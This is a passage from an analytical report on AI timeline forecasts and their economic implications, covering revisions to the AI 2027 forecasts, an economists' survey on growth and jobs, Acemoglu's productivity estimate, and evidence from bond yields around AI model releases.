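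The paper uses several methods to turn the new figure into a date, and most of the results fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest, February 2027, comes from keeping only those runs of the August model in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. Such runs were very unlikely under the model, so the ones that remain are extreme in other ways too. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May gives a later date. The paper examines what was wrong with the August model but reaches no firm conclusion.

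AI's time horizons are behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure is about one week, and even at the current pace it would take nearly six months to triple. Yet they estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI can speed up research a great deal without completing very long tasks alone, or their estimate of that contribution, 1.7, is too high.

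### When revisions show learning

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Each row of the table gives their medians for the milestone they were using at the time, except the last row, which gives the year they think it will probably arrive.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI or an intelligence explosion | 2028 | About 2031 |
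| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts moved by more than the differences between the dates in the table, because the dates are for different milestones. An Automated Coder should come before AGI, so replacing a 2028 date for AGI with a 2029 date for an Automated Coder is a delay of well over a year. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the latest revision is also larger than the difference in dates.

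The direction of honest revisions should be unpredictable, so a careful forecaster may change direction, but there is a limit to how much the forecast should move. If someone first gives an event a probability *p* and revises it until the outcome moves it to 0 or 1, the squares of all the revisions should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecast that starts at 40%, that is 0.24. Suppose it falls to 25%, then rises to 50% and 80%. If the event happens, the squares add up to 0.215, which is unremarkable. If it doesn't, they add up to 0.815, and the forecaster looks unstable. A single event therefore can't show whether such swings are learning or overreaction.

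Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revised his forecast in 2025 using a test he had named in advance. He had said that very fast progress that year might mean a time horizon of eight hours by about August. GPT-5's horizon was about two to three and a half hours, depending on the set of tasks, so he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence, although Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later.

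The April 2026 revision was also based mostly on new measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's enlarged set of tasks, results for three new models, and a shorter doubling time (4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5 for both). Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder, but he based that change on his impression of one model.

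Lifland's assessment of his own forecasts reversed within three months. The original *AI 2027* model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had set his personal forecast later, at 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate and that he was glad he had made the adjustment. By November he expected a harder milestone in 2027, which implied that even the original model's date was too late.

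In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were about two years apart, so they would have been tested at different times. Now what happens by the end of 2027 will count for or against both. But since August both forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies or governments deliberately slow it down in 2027, the test may not give a clear answer.

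## Economists' forecasts of growth, productivity and jobs

Economists expect AI to change the economy much less than people who extrapolate from AI progress do. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI that outperforms the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In a survey that closed in February 2026, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, close to the recent rate of 2.4%.

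On average, these economists gave a 61% chance to what the survey called moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they expected even very capable AI to have only modest effects on growth.

### A survey of economists

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The participating economists were younger, less widely published and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of especially well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups made little difference to the results.

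Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts. The growth figures are averages over five years.

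| Measure (United States) | Recent figure | Around 2030 | Around 2050 | Around 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
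| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines. The economists expected it to grow about 0.2 percentage points faster by 2030 and 0.5 points faster by 2050. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points.

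The economists' growth forecast looks cautious compared with those of AI company leaders, but it is high compared with official forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025 to 2029, mostly from government agencies, international bodies and banks, and eight of them were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two that extended to the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6% for that period.

Under rapid progress, the economists expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expected. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this down to 10 million and attribute those lost jobs to AI.

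The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects a participation rate of about 62% in 2050. Even assuming slow AI progress, the economists forecast a rate about three points lower. The accuracy of their forecast will depend on ageing and immigration as well as AI.

In their written explanations, economists most often argued that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% a year, because none ever has.

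The blog post *Groupthink* objects that the economists did not explain why the median household's income would keep rising while workers' share of output fell. Economic growth is enough to explain this. Under rapid progress, the American economy would be about 2.3 times its present size in 2050, so workers would earn nearly 90% more in total even with a 45% share. The median household's income, however, would rise by only 24%. Population growth accounts for some of the difference, but the forecasts also imply that most of the gains would go to households that are already well off.

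### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Cunningham (2025) argues in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite.

They asked each economist for a median, a pessimistic and an optimistic growth forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They fitted a curve to each set of answers and combined the curves into one distribution. They then divided its variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario,

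Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues split each term into a part due to economists' own uncertainty and a part due to differences between economists.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour participation, 2050 |
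|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's effects and other economic events | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario accounts for more than fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) calls the survey's results "the best set of estimates we have" and quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities. But nearly all of that 5.2% is individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

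The 0.3% is small because these economists think the speed of AI progress has little effect on growth. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. They expected rapid progress to raise growth by about 0.9 points by 2030, so a 10-point difference in probability changes an economist's growth forecast by about 0.09 points. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so this difference accounts for about 0.4% of its variance (0.09²/1.5²), close to the published figure.

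If the economists had expected rapid progress to produce 30% annual growth, the same 10-point difference would have changed their forecasts by almost three points. Cunningham could therefore be right about published forecasts even if Karger and colleagues are right about their respondents. The most extreme published forecasts come from people who expect AI to do nearly all human work, and few people with that view took part in the survey.

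### Objections to the scenarios

Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters who took part in the survey, criticized it in detail in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. In a similar survey, he forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the American economy about 260 times larger. The median superforecaster's forecast of 2.5% would make it about 1.6 times larger.

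He objected that the scenarios stop at 2030, although many of the questions concern 2050. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, only a couple of years apart. Someone else could choose the same scenario but expect AI to stop improving in 2031. The two would give very different forecasts for 2050, and the survey would classify their disagreement as economic even though it is about AI.

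Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate what AI can do from how fast it spreads. Existing firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, but sufficiently capable AI could start and run new firms, so how fast AI spreads would depend on how capable it is.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who choose "rapid" may have different kinds of AI in mind, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. The researchers think this had little effect because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Their explanation is reassuring about 2030 but does not answer the objection about 2050.

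The survey also displayed historical growth rates beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts close to past rates. Consistent with this, they also found that members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answered similar questions in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

*Groupthink* objects instead that all three scenarios "skew rosy", because even the slow one includes AI that reviews scientific literature as well as a capable doctoral student. This objection looks weak now, because leading models can complete week-long software tasks, so the slow scenario was probably too cautious about programming.

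The low response rate may matter more. Bayesian Investor notes that the researchers listed 2,209 AI industry professionals, before removing duplicates, and only 30 took part. He suspects that staff who saw AI having the largest effects were too busy to spend a day on a survey. Nobody has tested this, but the AI specialists' median forecast of 5.3% growth in 2050 under rapid progress was far below what some industry leaders predict.

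### Acemoglu's estimate

Other economists calculate AI's effect from the tasks that people do at work. The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

His method relies on the result that when a technology reduces the cost of some tasks, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. For example, if firms save 10% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.5%.

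Acemoglu used an earlier study's ratings of what language models could do to estimate that tasks making up about 20% of the economy were exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. AI saves about a quarter of labour costs on the tasks it affects. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, the total saving is about 15.4%. The gain is therefore

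20% × 23% × 15.4% ≈ 0.71%.

All three inputs are uncertain, and because they are multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the result. The table shows how the result varies with the inputs.

| Assumptions | Exposed share | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Twice the exposure | 40% | 23% | 15.4% | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
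| Firms automate every exposed task | 20% | 100% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 0.31 points |
| Both changes | 40% | 100% | 15.4% | 6.2% | 0.62 points |
| Both changes and twice the saving | 40% | 100% | 30.8% | 12.3% | 1.2 points |

Economists have published estimates across almost this whole range. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) used Acemoglu's formula. He put the exposed share at 40% and estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's.

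Arnon and Acemoglu started from the same ratings but interpreted them differently. The ratings sort tasks into five categories, one of which is for tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. The study that produced the ratings also gave the categories evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and this category received 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of the work, which was just below his threshold, so he left these tasks out. Arnon used the original definition and assumed that AI could do 70% of the work. Arnon's interpretation follows the ratings more closely, and it accounts for most of the difference.

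The assumption that firms will automate only 23% of exposed tasks is weaker still. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to build and maintain a system for each task. A single language model can do thousands of different tasks, so the share worth automating is probably higher. The assumed saving comes from a small number of trials in which AI raised productivity by about 10% to 55%. METR's trial of experienced programmers would have given a negative saving, and economists had badly overestimated its results.

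Philippe Aghion, another Nobel laureate, and his colleagues put their own readings of the evidence into the same formula. *Ignore the doomsayers* (Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel) reports a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) also uses earlier technological revolutions to estimate the effect, at 0.8 to 1.3 points.

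Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points from records of how people use its Claude models, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Such data may exaggerate the savings from AI, since people use it where it helps most. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 points in 2023.

### AI as a one-time shock

Cunningham observes that most of these forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock. Economists estimate what a particular generation of AI can do, work out how much firms would save by using it, and spread the gain over the years adoption takes. Once every firm that can benefit has adopted it, forecast growth returns to its old rate.

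Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s, and settles below 0.04. Arnon assumes that technical progress raises the saving on labour costs from 25% to 40% over several decades, which is slow compared with recent progress in AI.

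If each year's new models instead made another 4.6% of the economy worth automating, with the same cost saving as in Acemoglu's calculation, productivity would rise by 0.7% every year rather than every ten years. This could continue for about two decades before AI had reached every task. Acemoglu's formula allows such repeated gains, but he excludes them by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

He made that list when the best public model was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of three and a half minutes. The leading models of late 2026 have a time horizon of about a working week. The number of tasks in the economy that AI can do has grown much more slowly, because most jobs do not consist of long programming tasks. But an estimate based on the AI of 2023 is now better understood as a forecast of GPT-4's effect on the economy if progress had stopped there.

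According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu expects the list to grow slowly because he thinks AI will do less well at "hard" tasks than at "easy" ones. Success at an easy task is simple to measure and follows predictably from what the worker does, so AI can learn to do it better than people. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, depend heavily on context and give AI no clear measure of success to learn from, so at best it imitates an average worker.

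In this sense, writing a proof that a computer can check is an easy task, even if few people can do it. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore do not refute Acemoglu's argument, and the slower progress on ordinary work is consistent with it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, replies that difficulty is a continuum and that AI has been moving steadily along it.

The formula also leaves out new products, changes in quality, and any effect of AI on innovation. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that these include the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Aghion and colleagues call their own median of 0.68 points a lower bound because it does not include AI that produces new ideas.

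### Growth when AI does research

In most theories of economic growth, living standards rise over the long run because people discover better ways of doing things. A new drug or chip design has to be discovered only once, and then everyone can use it. The pace of discovery depends on how many researchers there are and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

A simple model shows what changes if AI can do research. Let *A* be the level of technology, *R* the amount of research, *c* a constant, and β a measure of how quickly ideas become harder to find. Then

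growth rate of *A* = *cR* / *A*^β.

When only people do research, *R* cannot grow faster than the supply of researchers in the long run. Each discovery takes more effort as *A* rises, and growth settles at a modest rate. If companies can spend extra output on AI researchers, *R* rises along with *A*. If it rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1 − β). When β is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time technology improves fourfold, and the economy accelerates without limit. When β is 1.5, the growth rate halves with each fourfold improvement.

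Companies can also reinvest their output in more chips and robots, which strengthens the feedback and makes acceleration possible at higher values of β. AI Frontiers illustrates such an acceleration with growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. Korinek's scenarios reach 18% a year, more than 200 times Acemoglu's estimate when both are expressed per year. AI Frontiers gives the ratio as 25 because it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

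Karger and colleagues cite a review that puts the chance of "explosive" growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. None of the groups in their own survey expected explosive growth, even if AI progressed rapidly.

#### The hardest remaining tasks

Automating most research or most production may not be enough, because the tasks that AI cannot do would limit the rest. A laboratory with a million AI scientists would still have to wait for clinical trials, and a building firm with perfect architectural software would still need bricklayers.

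Imagine an economy that needs many tasks in fixed proportions, with people doing all of them. AI then does a share *s* of the work at no cost, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. Output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

Automating half of all work doubles output, which adds about 3.5% a year if spread over twenty years. Automating 90% raises output tenfold, or about 12% a year over the same period. Growth stays limited until AI can do nearly everything, even though the automated tasks are free. In real economies, people can often substitute one product for another, which loosens this limit, but workers may be unable to move to the remaining tasks, which tightens it.

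By the same formula, the economists' forecast for rapid progress is cautious. They expected rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%. Over twenty years, the extra point makes output 22% larger, which requires AI to take over only 18% of work. Yet in the scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The forecast is defensible only if firms would leave most of this ability unused for two decades, or if most displaced workers would stop working instead of moving to other jobs. The economists expected many people to leave the labour force, but not nearly enough to account for the difference.

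The economist William Baumol described a related effect that makes the limit visible in ordinary statistics. As some products become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on those that do not, such as health care and education. Economy-wide productivity then increasingly depends on the sectors where productivity rises most slowly.

Jones and Tonetti combine automated research with these limits in a single model. They find that automating a task produces no immediate gain, since a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gains come afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the model, these gains continue for decades, so a formula based on a single cost saving leaves them out. But they arrive gradually, and the tasks still done by people continue to limit growth.

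### Employment so far

Economists often estimate which jobs a technology could affect, and readers often mistake these estimates for forecasts of job losses. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended these judgements to 702. Frey and Osborne thought the automation might take "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many jobs would disappear or when.

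"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. This estimate cannot be scored because the paper did not forecast how many jobs would be lost by a given date. Newspapers presented the figure as a prediction of mass unemployment, although it measured only exposure to automation. A decade later Goldman Sachs similarly estimated that AI would expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation, but it expected AI to replace only 7% of American employment and assist workers in another 63%.

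Exposure to AI may not predict which occupations shrink. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and found no relationship between the economists' answers and a standard measure of exposure. The economists expected personal care and health work to grow, and jobs for clerks and machine operators to decline.

Most research on actual job losses concerns young workers, because firms can cut entry-level hiring without dismissing anyone. The results are mixed:

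- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 study had found a relative decline of 13%.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026).
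- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).
- An earlier Danish study, which Karger and colleagues describe, found a decline among young workers like the American one, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI.

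The Danish and Canadian results suggest that something other than AI explains part of the decline, such as higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The American gap has grown, as one would expect if AI were responsible, but a long slump in technology hiring could also widen it.

Even if AI caused the whole 19%, the economists' forecasts could still be right. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the national total. The economists expected unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 to be 9.5% in 2030, or 11% if AI progressed rapidly.

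The economists' forecast for white-collar work looks less likely to be right. They expected its share of the labour force to rise from 20.4% in 2025 to 21% in 2030. According to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The report and the survey define white-collar work differently, and the decline began before the survey, so these figures don't settle whether the forecast is right. But the share would have to start rising again soon for it to be right.

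### Growth and productivity so far

Official figures do not yet show a large effect of AI. Over the five years to 2025, American GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year and output per hour worked by 1.9%. These averages include the pandemic years and would hardly reflect a change that began in 2025, so they are weak evidence against the more optimistic forecasts.

Labour participation has fallen faster than economists expected, from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The economists forecast 61% at the start of 2030, so more than a third of the expected decline happened in just over a fifth of the time. But monthly figures fluctuate, and an ageing population would lower participation even without AI.

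In May 2026, AI Frontiers wrote that the sceptics were "winning on points". Census data showed that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors were using AI, the pay gap between exposed and unexposed occupations had not narrowed, and American researchers were not producing noticeably more patents each. Most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs came later, but they would not add to GDP until people found uses for them.

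AI companies' revenue is consistent with the official figures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning roughly $30 billion a year, which is only about 0.1% of American GDP.

### Which forecasts can be scored

None of the main long-run forecasts can be scored yet. The first questions to resolve in the survey by Karger and colleagues are about politics. Respondents estimated the chance that the United States would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. Economists gave a 10% chance to a large retraining programme and a 15% chance to a government project to accelerate AI research. If neither happens, the Brier scores will be 0.01 and about 0.02, but they will provide almost no evidence of how well economists understand AI.

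The forecasts of growth from 2025 to 2029 and of participation at the start of 2030 can be scored in 2030. The growth question will not be a good test of the different views. The economists' median range for growth, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, was 1% to 4% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% under rapid progress, so growth of 3% would be well within both.

The forecasts for each scenario are even harder to score, because only the forecast for the scenario that occurs can be tested. The economists put the chance of slow or moderate AI progress at 86%, and in either case nobody will learn whether they were right that rapid progress would have produced growth of 3.5%.

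Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity are also hard to check, because statisticians measure total productivity and not the part that comes from AI. Suppose that productivity growth without AI has a known average but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Detecting an extra contribution of *x* percentage points at two standard errors would then take about (2/*x*)² years of data. The table applies this formula to four forecasts.

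| Forecast | Added growth per year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | About 800 |
| Arnon, at the peak | 0.2 points | 100 |
| Aghion and colleagues, median | 0.68 points | About 9 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | About 2 |

Acemoglu's forecast can be shown to be too low, but it is hard to confirm. If AI raises productivity growth by a full percentage point and the increase lasts, he will have been wrong. If productivity growth does not rise, the data will fit his estimate, Arnon's, and an estimate of zero equally well. Goldman Sachs's forecast is large enough to test, but the bank expected the extra growth in the ten years after AI becomes widespread and did not say when that would be.

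Growth over the next few years may not show whether cautious economists or those who expect explosive growth are right. Bayesian Investor, whose growth forecast for 2030 to 2050 was about thirteen times the economists', expected AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious only around early 2030. Growth of 2.5% until then would match the economists' forecast and would not surprise him.

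## What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors in long-term bonds have to act before growth figures show who is right about AI. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond today is guessing how rich people will be in 2056, and will lose money if the guess is bad, so the bond's price is a kind of forecast. Unlike survey respondents, who lose no money by answering carelessly, investors can profit from spotting a mistake in bond prices, and their trades help to correct it.

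Long-term interest rates suggest that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI soon, but the rates are compatible with a substantial chance that it will arrive within 30 years.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

The main argument comes from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which considers two extreme outcomes: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. People who expect either outcome soon have less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer or not to live to spend their savings. They therefore lend less, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

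In its simplest form, the relationship is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- ρ measures impatience, the return people would want for waiting a year even if they expected to be no richer.
- θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, a person who consumes 1% more values an additional dollar about 1.5% less.
- *g* is the expected annual growth of consumption per person.

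If ρ is 1% and θ is 1.5, the real interest rate is 4% when people expect growth of 2%, 8.5% when they expect 5%, and 46% when they expect 30%. A yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as impatience and adds to ρ, so a 3% risk would raise the rate from 4% to 7%.

Actual rates are far lower. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the end of March, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. The 30-year real yield is probably somewhat higher now, since the nominal yield rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.30% in late November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

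These rates are below even the 4% that the formula gives for ordinary growth. A θ of 1 would fit them better, but then growth of 5% would raise the rate only to 6%. The formula therefore predicts the direction of changes in rates better than their level.

Some evidence supports the relationship. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. None of this evidence includes growth close to 30%.

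### How large a chance would be visible

A bond's price reflects an average over possible futures, so investors can take transformative AI seriously without pushing rates very high. Suppose they give a probability *p* to AI arriving early enough to make the bond's final payment almost worthless to them, because by then they will be either dead or extremely rich. The bond is then worth only 1 − *p* times as much as it otherwise would be, and the yield on a bond lasting *T* years rises by

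−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*.

| Probability of transformative AI in time | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

With θ at 1.5, five years of 30% growth would make an extra dollar worth about a seventh as much. For that to happen before the ten-year bond matures, the growth would have to start by about 2031. If investors thought this 50% likely, the ten-year real rate would have to be about −4% without AI, which is hard to believe. A 25% chance would imply a rate of about zero without AI, which is low but not unheard of.

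The 30-year yield rules out much less. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of transforming society by 2040. Even if they all meant growth of 30% a year, their forecast would add only about 1.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield. Bond prices are therefore consistent with the panel's forecast. They are much harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, unless explosive growth comes many years later or investors are wrong.

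Halperin similarly thinks that interest rates rule out a confident market forecast of 30% growth within the next decade or so, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. Investors may not expect even a milder boom. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real rates are now lower than a sustained productivity boom would make them. He bases this on the eight years from the mid-1990s when American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%.

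### Bond yields when companies release new models

A more direct test is how bond investors react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields move around major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. To see whether chance could explain the results, it compares these dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

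Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should raise them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance when measured over the 15 trading days before and after each release (*p* = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but the evidence is weaker over 30 days on each side (*p* = 0.132).

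Metaculus users moved their median date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. They did not rise around the other 13, perhaps because those releases were not really bad news about AI progress. Even around those 13, forecasters on a separate question became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

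Taken literally, a formula like the one above implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 points, more than half of the 2.5% growth that economists forecast. Investors are unlikely to have concluded from ChatGPT and its successors that growth would slow that much.

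Economists have suggested several other reasons why good news about AI might lower yields:

- The gains may go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond yields expect to lose income. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero.
- Rich households save more of their income. If AI makes them richer, they will have more money to put into safe bonds.
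- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default.
- Growth may come as new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones. People who expect to be able to buy an extra decade of healthy life might save more for it.

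The bond investor PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall came from a lower term premium, the extra return that investors want for tying up money for a long time. That half need not reflect any change in expected growth.

The evidence that AI releases move asset prices is stronger than the evidence for what those moves mean, and people have interpreted the study differently. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

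#### Follow-up studies

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to models whose developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, made four estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed. The estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021. Their changes over the three days around each of 26 AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI releases do not explain the rise.

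This supports the earlier result but is not an independent replication, because it uses the same bond market and almost the same dates (Christensen and Rudebusch corrected one, for a Google model, by seven weeks). Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, but their list of AI news begins with ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither study covers 2026, when the largest surprises in AI occurred.

### Government borrowing and data centres

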